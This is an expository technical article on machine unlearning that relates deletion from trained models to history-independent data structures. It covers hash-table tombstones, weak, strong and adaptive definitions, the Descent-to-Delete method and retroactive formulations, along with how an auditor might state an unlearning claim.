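# History independence as a test of machine unlearning

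## Background: deletion from trained models and history-independent data structures

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a model that has already learned from them. Demand for it comes largely from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data, and California and several other American states have enacted similar rights. The meaning of erasure is fairly clear in a database, where the organisation can delete the row that holds a person's record. It is less clear in a trained model, which has no such row, only numerical weights that training adjusted while the person's record was among the examples.

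One proposed definition of erasure for trained models comes from the theory of data structures. A data structure is history independent if its stored form depends only on its current contents, not on the insertions and deletions that produced them. Applied to a model, this means that after a deletion the model must be statistically indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained without the deleted data.

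### Why deleting the record is not enough

A neural network starts with random weights. At each training step, the software draws a small batch of examples, measures the network's error on them, computes how that error changes with each weight (the gradient), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The update is w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(w(t), B(t)), where B(t) is the batch at step t, g is the gradient and η is a small constant called the learning rate. If a patient's record is in the fifth batch, it contributes to the fifth gradient and so shifts the weights. The sixth gradient is computed from those shifted weights, so the record affects the sixth update even though the sixth batch does not contain it, and it affects every later update in the same way.

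Deleting the patient's file from the disk does not change the trained weights. Subtracting the record's own gradient from the finished weights doesn't help much either, because the record also influenced later updates, and those effects remain. A record can be removed completely from an average if the total and count are kept, by subtracting its value from the total and one from the count. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, say that unlearning is hard partly because training is incremental, with each update depending on earlier ones. They add that nobody has an efficient way to measure how much a single example changed the weights of a deep network.

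*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which attackers who could only query a language model extracted hundreds of verbatim training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive. The amount extracted grows with the size of the model and with how often a text recurs in the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), which draws on tests of models that anyone can download, reports that extraction of books is a larger problem than researchers had thought.

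The term "machine unlearning" dates to *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, then at Columbia University. They started from what they called the data's lineage, which consists of the backups, statistics, models and predictions that a system derives from a piece of raw data, and whatever it derives from those in turn. Secure deletion prevents anyone from recovering a file from the storage medium, but it leaves most of the lineage in place. For example, an attacker with access to a model for dosing the drug warfarin and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75 percent accuracy. In another example, a colleague in their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The colleague kept getting news about the show on his phone after he had deleted the search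 from his history.

Cao and Yang wanted a system to revert the effects of deleted data so that it would run "as if the data had never existed". They proposed judging such systems by how completely and how quickly they forget. Retraining from scratch without the data forgets completely but is slow. Removing one corrupted sample from Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took more than a day by retraining. Cao and Yang's method took less than a second, but it requires an algorithm that uses the data only through a small number of sums, which in practice excludes deep networks.

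Later work kept the same goal and settled on standard terms. The forget set is the training examples that someone has asked to have deleted, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) still describes a model trained from scratch on the retain set as the usual gold standard. Exact unlearning produces models with the same probability distribution as retraining from scratch on the retain set. Approximate unlearning allows some difference between the two distributions, which is provably bounded for some methods and only estimated by experiment for others.

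### The same contents in two layouts

The requirement "as if it had never existed" is easier to understand for a dictionary, a data structure much simpler than a neural network. A dictionary stores values under keys and lets a user insert, delete and look up entries. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a dictionary's logical state, which is what it is supposed to contain now, from its physical state, which is what is actually in memory.

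Programmers usually build dictionaries as hash tables. A hash table has numbered cells and a rule that assigns each key to a cell. For example, a table with five cells, numbered 0 to 4, might assign each key to the cell that matches its remainder when divided by 5. If another key already occupies that cell, the program tries the next one, going back to cell 0 after cell 4.

A search moves along the cells until it finds its key or reaches an empty cell, so emptying a deleted key's cell could make later searches miss keys stored beyond it. The common solution is to leave a marker in the cell, called a tombstone, that searches skip.

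Suppose two clinics each hold records for patients 4, 7 and 12. The first clinic enrolled only these patients, in that order. The second enrolled patients 4, 7, 2 and 12, in that order, then deleted patient 2's record at the patient's request.

| History | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | As a sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 4, 7, 12 | empty | empty | 7 | 12 | 4 | 4, 7, 12 |
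| Insert 4, 7, 2, 12, then delete 2 | 12 | empty | 7 | tombstone | 4 | 4, 7, 12 |

Both clinics have the same logical state, and every lookup returns the same answer. But anyone who can read the second clinic's memory can see that a deletion took place and where. The position also narrows down the missing patient's number. Cell 1 is empty, so a key could have reached cell 3 only by starting from cell 2 or 3, which means the number must leave a remainder of 2 or 3.

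Wiping the tombstone would break the search for patient 12 and still not fix this problem. That patient's record belongs in cell 2 but sits in cell 0, which can happen only if cells 2, 3 and 4 were all full when it arrived. In discussing data retention laws, Bajaj, Chakraborti and Sion (2015) point out in *Practical Foundations of History Independence* that overwriting a deleted record does not undo its effect on how the surviving records are arranged. From that arrangement, someone may be able to work out whether a database of HIV patients ever held John's record. A table can also leak its history when nothing has been deleted. In one of their examples, which has three cells, the keys 3, 6 and 9 all belong in the first cell, so the finished table lists them in order of arrival.

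The sorted list in the last column has neither problem. Each set of keys has exactly one sorted order, and the program produces it regardless of earlier operations. However, insertion can be slow, since adding a key near the front of a long list means moving everything behind it. Cohen and colleagues point out that this slowness is avoidable, because Blelloch and Golovin described a history-independent hash table in 2007 whose operations take constant time on average.

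### Where history independence came from

The original worry was about drafts of documents. In a 1996 MIT memo, *An Oblivious Data Structure and its Applications to Cryptography*, which preceded his 1997 conference paper *Oblivious Data Structures*, Micciancio considered a text editor that updates a document's digital signature as the author types. Re-signing the whole text after every edit would be wasteful, so Bellare, Goldreich and Goldwasser had proposed storing the blocks of text as the leaves of a tree in which each internal node holds a signature of its children. An edit then affects only one path from leaf to root.

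The shape of such a tree depends on the order of the edits. Each internal node can have two or three children, and if the writer adds all the blocks from left to right, nearly every internal node ends up with two. The recipient of a finished letter could therefore learn something from the signature about earlier versions, which the writer may want to keep private.

Micciancio solved this by randomising the tree's shape. The program tosses a coin to decide whether a node has two or three children (except near the end of a level, where there may be no choice), and after an edit it tosses again only for nodes close to the affected path. Building a tree afresh on a set of leaves L gives a probability distribution over trees, π(L). Micciancio proved that deleting a leaf k from a tree drawn from π(L) gives a tree with distribution π(L∖{k}), the same as building afresh without k, and that insertion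 has the corresponding property. The expected time for an edit grows only logarithmically with the number of leaves.

Naor and Teague's *Anti-persistence* (2001) extended the concern to data structures in general, where someone with access to the memory may learn things that the ordinary interface would not disclose. They called word processors that quietly keep old versions the most egregious case. Microsoft Word's "Fast Save" feature, for example, appended a log of edits to the file instead of rewriting it. *Anti-Persistence on Persistent Storage* (Bender, Berry and colleagues, 2016) notes that an adversary could recover earlier versions from the log, and that between 10 and 30 percent of Word documents online contained such data. Naor and Teague also distinguished a weaker form of history independence, for an observer who sees the memory once, from a stronger form, for one who sees it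 repeatedly.

### Why models call for distributions

A sorted list has only one correct layout for given contents, so two lists can be compared entry by entry. Micciancio's tree can take many shapes for the same contents, so one can require only that each shape occur with the right probability. The same limit applies to neural networks, because two training runs on identical data normally produce different weights.

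Some of the randomness in training is deliberate. The software draws the initial weights at random and shuffles the examples, and many training recipes add other random steps such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the first two sources for a language model with 300 million weights, using five runs for each setting. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either source alone produced most of the spread, and the combined figure is well below the 0.0105 or so expected if the two added up as independent errors. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also reports substantial differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion weights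 when only the initial weights changed.

The rest comes from hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel threads, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists further causes in the software, such as the automatic choice of a calculation method. Engineers can suppress some of this variation. For example, the RepOps library, which *Verde* (2025) describes, fixes the order of operations across different hardware.

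Differences this small matter because training magnifies them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained pairs of networks under identical conditions, except that they changed one initial weight in one network by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The loss changed by about 18 million times as much as the weight had, and the finished models varied about as much as models trained with different random seeds (the seed is the number that determines the software's random choices).

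How much of this shows in behaviour depends on what one measures. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights and finds that training dynamics were highly consistent apart from a few outlier runs. But averages can hide large differences between classes. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites earlier work by Pham and colleagues in which hardware and software effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percent and accuracy on individual classes by up to 52.4 percent. Its own 186 experiments, on image classifiers and forecasting models, used 100 seeds each. The results often did not follow a bell curve, so the three to ten runs that most studies use may miss the tails.

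Comparing the weights of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model shows very little about whether a point was deleted. Bourtoule and colleagues observe that models with different weights may have been trained on the same data, and that models with the same weights may have been trained on different data. Their definition therefore requires the distribution of models after training on a point and unlearning it to be identical to the distribution after training without it.

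Identical distributions are a lot to ask, and much of the literature settles for close ones. The usual measure of closeness comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to limit what published results disclose about any one person. Following Cohen and colleagues, two distributions P and Q are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every event E,

P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ and Q(E) ≤ e^ε · P(E) + δ.

Let P describe the unlearned models and Q the retrained ones, and let E be the event that a model completes a certain sentence from the forget set. Suppose 2 percent of retrained models do so, because the sentence is partly guessable from other text. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the factor e^ε is about 1.65, and the two inequalities limit the share among unlearned models to between roughly 1.2 and 3.4 percent. If no retrained model ever completed the sentence, at most 0.1 percent of unlearned models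 could, a limit set by δ. Under the same inequalities, someone who receives one model, and knows that a fair coin decided whether it was unlearned or retrained, can guess correctly at most about 62 percent of the time.

The bound must hold for every event, including those nobody has thought to test. Setting ε and δ to zero restores the requirement that the distributions be identical. Bourtoule and colleagues accept only this exact standard, because they take forgetting to mean that the deleted point contributes nothing. In *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) also accept approximate methods if they come with a verifiable guarantee.

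### Training data as logical state, model as physical state

Cohen and colleagues make the link between the two fields explicit by treating a machine-learning system as a dictionary of training examples, where adding an example is insertion and unlearning it is deletion. The current set of training examples is then the logical state, and the model is the physical state. Training on everything and then unlearning the forget set has a different history from training on the retain set alone, but both end with the same set of examples. They conclude that, technicalities aside, a model is history independent if and only if it satisfies machine unlearning.

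The formulas match as well. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) calls an algorithm U an exact unlearning method for a training algorithm A when

𝒫(U(D, D_f, A(D))) = 𝒫(A(D∖D_f)),

where D is the full training set, D_f the forget set and 𝒫 the distribution of the resulting models. Put a set of leaves for D, the building of a fresh tree for A and the deletion of a leaf for U, and this is the equation that Micciancio proved for his trees in 1996. He had the advantage of designing the building procedure himself so that cheap deletions would be possible, whereas most training algorithms took their present form for other reasons.

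The analogy does not specify how much of the system counts as the physical state. A company that trains a model may also keep the dataset, gradients, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Some definitions of unlearning constrain only the released model, while others, as Cohen and colleagues note, also cover the company's internal state. Under the narrower definitions, the company could keep a checkpoint saved before the deletion.

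## Stating the requirement: which form of history independence is claimed

A company that kept such a checkpoint could truthfully report that its released model meets one published definition of unlearning, even though it fails another. An auditor therefore has to establish first which form of history independence the company claims. The forms differ in how much of the system they cover, how often an observer may look at it, and whether people may choose their deletion requests after seeing what the model does.

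### Weak and strong forms

Cohen and colleagues start from an abstract data type and an implementation. An abstract data type specifies the next logical state and the output for each operation and current logical state. An implementation is a program that takes an operation and the current physical state and produces the next physical state and an output. It may use random bits.

The choice of data type decides part of the audit, because the physical state is allowed to reveal anything the logical state contains. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the logical state of a public bulletin board is the list of posts in order of arrival, so its memory is allowed to reveal that order. A dictionary's logical state is only a set of keys with their values, so its memory must not reveal the order in which they were added.

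Two sequences of operations, σ and σ′, are logically equivalent if they lead to the same logical state. The histories of the two clinics are equivalent in this sense, since both end with patients 4, 7 and 12. Write Impl(σ) for the physical state after the program has run σ from an empty start. The implementation is weakly history independent if, for all logically equivalent σ and σ′,

Impl(σ) and Impl(σ′) have the same distribution.

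Strong history independence extends this requirement to every starting state. If two sequences σ and σ′ lead from any physical state s to the same contents, Impl(σ, s) and Impl(σ′, s) must be the same distribution.

The weak form is enough against someone who steals a laptop, but Bajaj and colleagues point out that only the strong form protects against an insider who regularly obtains memory dumps. In their three-cell table, keys 3 and 6 both map to the first cell, so the set {1, 3, 6} can be stored as 3, 1, 6 or as 6, 1, 3. A program can hide the insertion order by choosing between the two layouts at random.

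Suppose the program tosses a coin to choose the layout each time the contents change. The thief then sees either layout with probability one half, whatever the history. But an insider who copies the memory on Monday and again on Friday can learn more. If nobody changed the table in between, the copies are identical. If someone deleted key 6 and put it back, the program tossed the coin again, and the copies differ half the time. An insider who finds that the copies differ therefore knows that the table was changed between Monday and Friday.

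The only way to avoid this is to have a single layout for each set of contents. Deleting a key and reinserting it is logically equivalent to doing nothing, which leaves the memory unchanged. Strong history independence therefore requires any sequence of operations that returns to the same contents to restore the exact layout with certainty. Suppose that building some set of contents from the empty table could produce either of two layouts, X and Y. From X, we empty the table and build the contents again. Emptying must restore the original empty layout, because the table began empty and is empty again. Rebuilding from that layout can produce Y, which contradicts the requirement that emptying and rebuilding restore X.

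Hartline, Hong and Mohr (2005), in *Characterizing History Independent Data Structures*, showed that strongly history-independent structures have canonical representations "for the most part". *History-Independent Dynamic Partitioning*, by Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues, gives two conditions for this. Every logical state must be reachable from every other, and the program may draw random bits only once, at the start, for example to choose a hash function. Once those bits are drawn, each logical state has exactly one representation in memory. Cohen and colleagues prove that the first condition holds for any data type with logical deletion, their term for deletion that leaves the logical state as if the deleted person had never done anything. Deleting everyone in turn therefore leads back to the initial state.

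Canonical representations can take more work to maintain, because many efficient structures save work by letting the layout depend on past operations. The B-tree, a common database index, splits a block of entries when the block is full and merges blocks only when one is nearly empty. Suppose a block holds at most 90 entries and is merged with a neighbour when fewer than 30 remain. Then 80 entries may occupy two blocks of 40 if there were once 90 or more, but they sit in one block if the count never reached 90. The gap between the two thresholds makes the layout depend on history, but Bender and colleagues point out that it also keeps updates fast, since otherwise someone could force repeated splits and merges by inserting and deleting the same entry.

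For a model, strong history independence means that once the seed is fixed, each training set corresponds to exactly one set of weights. After a deletion, the company would have to produce weights identical, bit for bit, to those from retraining from scratch with the original seed. Cao and Yang's methods meet this standard because they are deterministic. It is very hard to meet for a deep network because a rounding difference can spread so far. Weak history independence requires only that the weights have the same distribution as they would after retraining from scratch. Most of the unlearning literature adopts or approximates this weaker requirement.

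Neither form requires the system to be useful. A program that stores and returns nothing is strongly history independent, and so is a model that ignores its training data. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave accuracy out of the definitions and treat it separately. History independence makes accuracy easier to evaluate, because you only need to measure it on one sequence of operations for each possible set of contents.

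### Requests that depend on what the model does

Either definition can allow small differences by replacing "the same distribution" with (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. This relaxation can cause problems because the definitions compare two sequences fixed before the program draws its random bits. Cohen and colleagues construct a program that exploits this.

When it starts, the program draws n random bits, r, then stores and prints them. If the first operation it then receives is the insertion of r, it records every later operation. Otherwise it ignores all operations and keeps only r in memory. If n is 20, a sequence written down in advance has about a one in a million chance of starting with the insertion of r. In all other cases the contents of memory don't depend on the sequence. The program therefore passes the approximate definition, even in its strong form, with ε = 0 and δ of around one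 in a million.

The program fails with certainty if someone can read r before choosing the operations, although it scored nearly perfectly under the definition with fixed sequences. That person can insert r, insert patient 7 and then delete patient 7, and the program records all three operations. Inserting r alone is logically equivalent but leaves a different record.

In practice, deletion requests can also depend on a model's earlier outputs. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) give the example of people who ask for deletion after security researchers publish an attack that identifies them in the training data. Earlier proofs for several methods assumed that the deleted examples were independent of the randomness used in training. Gupta and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when people delete their data because of what a model revealed about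 them, since the model's behaviour depends on that randomness.

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, illustrate the difference with two people. Alice tries a language model and sees no reason to object. Weeks later, after other people's deletions have changed the weights, the model begins to repeat her personal information, so she asks for its removal. Her request is adaptive. Bob may test a model only before its release. It doesn't repeat his information, so he makes no request. The company then processes everyone else's deletions, and the final model does repeat his information, but he can no longer object.

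The word "non-adaptive" covers two different assumptions. Cianfarani and Cohen count requests as non-adaptive if people fix them after seeing the initial model but before any update. Gupta and colleagues require requests to be independent of every published model, including the first. They defeat sharded training, which splits the data at random among several models, with an attack whose deletions can all be chosen using only the first model. A guarantee for non-adaptive requests in their stricter sense therefore doesn't cover that attack. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) grades adaptivity more finely, by letting the requester see at most p earlier outputs before each request.

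The distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive requests doesn't matter for some methods. According to Gupta and colleagues, deterministic methods withstand adaptive requests, and so do methods that use only random numbers drawn after the request arrives. Methods that rely on random choices made during the original training generally do not. Cianfarani and Cohen report that non-adaptive definitions are still popular.

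### The adaptive game

Cohen and colleagues fix the definition by turning it into a game between the program and an adversary who represents everyone who sends requests.

1. The program receives a string of random bits, R.
2. The adversary sends operations one at a time. Each may depend on all earlier operations and outputs, and the adversary decides when to stop. The result is a sequence σ, a list of outputs and a final physical state s.
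3. The adversary names a second sequence, σ*, that is logically equivalent to σ. In unlearning, this would normally be the shortest way to arrive at the same training set.
4. The program runs σ* from an empty start with random bits R*, which gives a state s*.
5. The program satisfies the definition if the adversary's view together with s is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the same view together with s*. The view consists of σ, σ* and the outputs.

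If the adversary names a sequence that is not equivalent, the game sets s* equal to s, so the adversary gains nothing by doing so. The program in the previous example fails because the adversary can see r in the outputs and can see the recorded operations in s.

The game has two versions, which differ in R*, the randomness used in the second run. The second run reuses R in the identical-randomness version and uses new bits in the fresh-randomness version. A program satisfies adaptive history independence if it passes either version, but the two are not interchangeable.

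The hash table of Blelloch and Golovin has one layout for each set of keys once the hash function is fixed. It passes perfectly with identical randomness, since σ and σ* give the same table, but it generally fails with fresh randomness. Its answers may leak something about the hash function, for instance through the number of cells a search visits. The adversary can check the final table against this information, and a table built with a new hash function will usually not match it.

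For a model, identical randomness requires that the company could have reached its current state by retraining with the original seed. Fresh randomness requires that the state look like that of an ordinary new training run, even to someone who chose the deletions after seeing earlier models. Sharded training can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. If the seed determines which model each example goes to and how each model trains, deleting examples and retraining the affected models gives exactly the state that the original seed would give on the remaining data. But an adversary can choose deletions that leave an assignment of examples very unlike what a new seed would ordinarily produce.

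Cohen and colleagues remark that when a method is exact, it is enough to consider fixed requests. This is true for structures with one representation per seed, if the second run uses the same seed. It isn't true in general, because Gupta and colleagues proved that some forms of sharded training are exact for fixed requests but have no useful guarantee for adaptive ones.

Requiring fresh randomness can also be too strict. If a company stores the last model it published, the stored copy matches the published one, whereas a new training run would almost certainly produce a different model. The adversary could then tell s from s* even though nothing improper had happened. Cohen and colleagues, who apply the game to machine learning, avoid this problem by leaving the outputs out of the comparison. They require (σ, s) to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from (σ, s*).

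### Earlier definitions of unlearning as weaker forms

Cohen and colleagues call the data type for this application Updatable ML. It extends their dictionary of training examples with a predict operation, which returns a model trained on the current collection. The collection can contain duplicates but has no order. Every history has a standard equivalent, which leaves out all examples that were added and later deleted and inserts the rest in a fixed order, such as alphabetical.

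Cohen and colleagues argue that the definitions in this literature are all versions of adaptive history independence for Updatable ML, each weaker in at least one respect. The definitions they compare include the first for randomised algorithms, from *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart and colleagues, 2019), and those in *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020), *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah and colleagues, 2021) and *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari and colleagues, 2021). The comparison also covers definitions by Bourtoule and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues.

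| Weakening | What the definition leaves open | Definitions that have it, according to Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions only, after one initial batch of data | What happens when people add data later | Ginart and colleagues; Ullah and colleagues; Sekhari and colleagues |
| One output instead of the whole state | Stored models, checkpoints and later outputs | Neel and colleagues; Sekhari and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues |
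| Requests fixed in advance | Requests prompted by the model's behaviour | All except Gupta and colleagues, who still fix the number of requests in advance |
| One-sided closeness | Behaviour that is common in retrained models and missing from unlearned ones | Ginart and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues |

A method may satisfy a stronger condition than its designers' definition requires. Neel and colleagues, for instance, define unlearning for fixed sequences of requests but add that the guarantees of their basic algorithms also hold for adaptive ones. Cohen and colleagues say that, as far as they know, every actual unlearning algorithm satisfies the two-sided condition, including those whose designers required only the one-sided condition.

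The one-sided condition requires that no event be much more likely under unlearning than under retraining, with no limit in the other direction. If 20 percent of retrained models misclassify a certain photograph, the two-sided condition with a factor of 1.35 and a negligible additive term requires at least about 15 percent of unlearned models to misclassify it too. The one-sided condition allows the share to be zero. If it is zero, anyone who sees the mistake knows that the company retrained. Gupta and colleagues accept this because they are concerned with evidence that a company did not retrain.

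Cohen and colleagues note that even the definitions that cover the whole state do not address how the system represents its data internally. A company could retrain its model perfectly and still keep the remaining training examples in a hash table with a tombstone marking where the deleted record was. An auditor of the whole state therefore has to inspect the database as well as the weights.

### A clean published model with a secret state behind it

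*Descent-to-Delete* contains a method that clearly shows the difference between the output and the whole state. Neel and colleagues consider models whose training loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Some regression models have this property, but deep networks do not.

The company trains by gradient descent until the weights are close to the minimum of the loss. It stores these weights and publishes a copy with Gaussian noise added to each one. When someone asks for deletion, the company removes the example from the data, runs a few more steps of gradient descent from the stored weights, stores the result and publishes a copy with new noise.

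This works because a deletion moves the lowest point only slightly. If the dataset has n examples, the shift is at most 2L/(mn), where L limits how steep the loss on any one example can be and m is the smallest curvature of the bowl. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the lowest point by at most γ = (M − m)/(M + m), where M is the largest curvature. Neel and colleagues allow the dataset to shrink to half its original size, which doubles the possible shift to 4L/(mn). If the stored weights were at distance d before a deletion, then after I further steps the distance is at most γ^I·(d + 4L/(mn)). However many deletions follow, it therefore never exceeds

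(4L/(mn)) · γ^I/(1 − γ^I).

With M = 3m, each step halves the distance to the lowest point. After ten steps per deletion, the stored weights are no further from that point than about a thousandth of the largest shift a single deletion can cause. The remaining error still depends on the history, since retraining from scratch would give slightly different weights. The noise hides this difference in the published model, but the stored weights carry no noise, so a thief who copied them might be able to detect it.

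Neel and colleagues call the stored weights secret state and use the term "perfect unlearning" only for methods that need none. The company can meet this standard by discarding the clean weights, storing only the noisy published ones and starting from those at the next deletion. Because the noisy weights are further from the lowest point, each deletion then takes more steps. For a model with 1,000 weights, M = 3m, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, their theorem requires at least 18 steps at the first deletion and 19 at the millionth. The version with secret state works with any number of steps, though fewer steps need more noise.

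For this class of models, covering the saved weights adds little difficulty. Covering them is harder when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, for example when it is flat around its minimum. In that case, Neel and colleagues could obtain useful guarantees only by keeping some of the algorithm's state secret.

Cohen and colleagues prefer to constrain the state even when nobody outside the company sees its stored weights, because a company that meets a restriction on behaviour alone today could publish those weights next year and expose traces of deleted data. If the state contains no such traces, nothing the company later does with it can reveal more than a retrained system would.

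### From adaptive history independence to an unlearning guarantee

Gupta and colleagues state their requirement with three parameters. An algorithm satisfies (α, β, γ)-unlearning if, with probability at least 1 − γ over the requests that arise, every event E satisfies

P(unlearned models in E | requests) ≤ e^α · P(retrained models in E) + β.

Here γ is the share of request histories for which the guarantee may fail altogether. It is different from the γ used above for the rate of gradient descent.

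Cohen and colleagues prove that a system for Updatable ML with (ε, δ)-adaptive history independence, in the version with fresh randomness, also satisfies this requirement for every β > 0, with

α = 3ε and γ = 2δ/β + 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)).

If ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 10⁻³, then α is 0.3. The first term of γ is 0.002 and the second is about 0.00002, so γ is about 0.002. In all but about two in a thousand histories, the probability of any behaviour of the unlearned models is at most 1.35 times its probability under retraining, plus 0.001.

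The numbers get worse because the two definitions treat requests differently. Adaptive history independence compares requests and state jointly, so a rare sequence of requests may lead to a very bad state as long as δ covers the sequence's total probability. The unlearning definition compares the models after a particular sequence has occurred, so a rare bad case is no longer averaged with the others. The guarantee weakens mainly through the first term of γ, which makes γ roughly 2δ/β. Lowering β to 10⁻⁵ raises γ to 0.2, and at β = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing. An auditor who needs both β and γ to be small must require a much smaller δ at the outset.

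The converse is false for three reasons. Gupta and colleagues constrain only the current collection of models, so the company may store other data that affects later updates. Their condition is also one-sided. Finally, they fix the number of requests before the interaction begins, while the adversary in the game may stop at any time. For example, a system might have an independent 1 percent chance at each update of revealing a deleted record until the next update. An adversary who must choose in advance which update to check would catch this 1 percent of the time, while one who can watch each update and stop when a record is revealed would succeed within 100 updates about 63 percent of the time.

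Cohen and colleagues consider the two definitions, once these three points are repaired, so close that a formal proof of equivalence would be nearly a tautology. They also conjecture that the algorithms of Gupta and colleagues fully satisfy adaptive history independence. Proving this conjecture would require a two-sided version of one of the bounds those algorithms rely on.

### Writing the claim down

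The auditor first records which part of the system the claim covers. This may be the published model, the saved weights, or everything the company keeps, including checkpoints, logs and the training database.

The second is when the claim holds. The adaptive game covers the state at one moment, and Cohen and colleagues leave a version with repeated inspections for future work. A claim about all later behaviour must either cover the whole state at that moment or include a separate guarantee for each later output. It also matters whether the company knows when the inspection will happen. Bender and colleagues describe "auditable" data structures, which can quickly prepare for an observation, for example by flushing a log of recent transactions. Such a system might fail a surprise inspection even though it would pass an announced one. If the company needs the log to recover from a crash, the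 auditor can explicitly allow this with one of the intermediate forms of history independence that Bajaj and colleagues define, under which a system may reveal, say, its last k operations and nothing earlier.

The third is whether people choose their requests before training, after seeing the first model, or at any time in response to any output. If the company's method makes random choices during training and its proof assumes requests are fixed in advance, the proof doesn't cover a public service that accepts deletion requests while people are using the model.

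The last is the degree of closeness, with values for ε and δ and a statement of whether the bound holds in both directions. Gupta and colleagues warn that a company could advertise a deletion guarantee with parameters so large that it is almost meaningless, and they recommend that any public description include the values. They say the constants in their own theorems are too large to be useful in most realistic settings.

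A complete claim might read, "For any adaptive choice of requests and any stopping time, the requests together with our saved weights, checkpoints and training database are (0.1, 10⁻⁶)-indistinguishable from the same requests together with the state of a fresh training run on the remaining data." The auditor can test or try to prove each part of this claim once the company has specified which training run it means.

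## Choosing the retraining procedure to compare with

A company that promises to match "a fresh training run on the remaining data" could mean any of several distributions of models. Retraining can follow the order in which the data arrived or ignore it. It can also make the decisions surrounding the original run again or reuse them. Each choice gives a different reference procedure, and an unlearned model may match one but not another.

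### What counts as the current contents

A toy model has a single weight w that starts at 0. Each training example is a number, and training on it moves w halfway towards that number. Training on 2 and then on 6 takes w to 1 and then to 3.5. In the opposite order, w goes to 3 and then to 2.5. The phrase "the model trained on 2 and 6" could therefore refer to either of two models.

If the software shuffles the examples first, w ends at 3.5 or 2.5 with probability one half each, whichever example the company received first. In general, for a dataset D of n examples in a uniformly random order π,

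P(w | D) = (1/n!) · Σ_π P(w | D in order π).

Changing the order in which examples arrive only rearranges the terms of this sum. Shuffling makes the order part of the randomness of training, so the contents can be an unordered set of examples.

A fixed curriculum involves no such averaging. If the company always trains in order of arrival, w depends partly on that order. Even complete retraining fails history independence for a plain set, because two companies that received the same examples in different orders get different weights. The contents have to include the order, as they do for the bulletin board that Cohen and colleagues describe. A curriculum that sorts examples by one of their own properties, such as length, doesn't cause this problem, because the set determines the order (given a fixed rule for ties).

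Developers usually train large language models in stages, for example on general web text, then specialist text, then sample conversations. The training software shuffles the examples within each stage but never moves them between stages, so the contents are a sequence of sets, one per stage.

| Current contents | What the model may reveal besides the surviving examples | Suitable reference procedure |
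|---|---|---|
| Set | Nothing | One stage with a new shuffle |
| Ordered list | Their order of arrival | Training in order of arrival |
| Time-stamped items | When each one arrived, including gaps | Replaying the original schedule of updates |
| Sequence of stages | The stage each one belongs to | The same stages, with a new shuffle in each |

When the contents include more, fewer histories count as equivalent, so the requirement is weaker. If a company treated its complete log of insertions and deletions as part of the contents, any system would pass. The condition of logical deletion rules this out, because the log would still list the deleted person's operations.

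### Retroactivity keeps the arrival times

*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition for time-stamped contents. It adapts the definition from retroactive data structures, which let a user change a past operation and then query the present. Demaine, Iacono and Langerman introduced these structures in 2007.

In each round, the system receives additions and deletions and returns an answer, which could be a model. Every added item carries its round number as a stamp, and a deletion must name both the item and its stamp. Two histories unite at round i if they have the same stamped items in round i and in every later round. A system is retroactive if, whenever two histories unite at round i, its answers from round i onwards have the same joint distribution under both.

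Kaplan and colleagues illustrate this with a six-round history, shown here beside a shorter one whose only operation is adding *a* in round 1. The subscripts are the stamps.

| Round | Operations in the long history | Items, long history | Count | Items, short history | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add a | a₁ | 1 | a₁ | 1 |
| 2 | Add b twice | a₁, b₂, b₂ | 3 | a₁ | 1 |
| 3 | Delete b₂ | a₁, b₂ | 2 | a₁ | 1 |
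| 4 | Delete b₁ | a₁, b₂ | 2 | a₁ | 1 |
| 5 | Delete b₂ | a₁ | 1 | a₁ | 1 |
| 6 | Delete b₂ | a₁ | 1 | a₁ | 1 |

The deletion in round 4 has no effect because nobody added b in round 1, and the deletion in round 6 has no effect because no copies are left. The histories converge at round 5, and from then on a retroactive system's answers must not reveal that b ever existed, though its answers in rounds 2 to 4 may. Each deletion removes only one copy, so a person whose record appears twice in the data needs two deletions.

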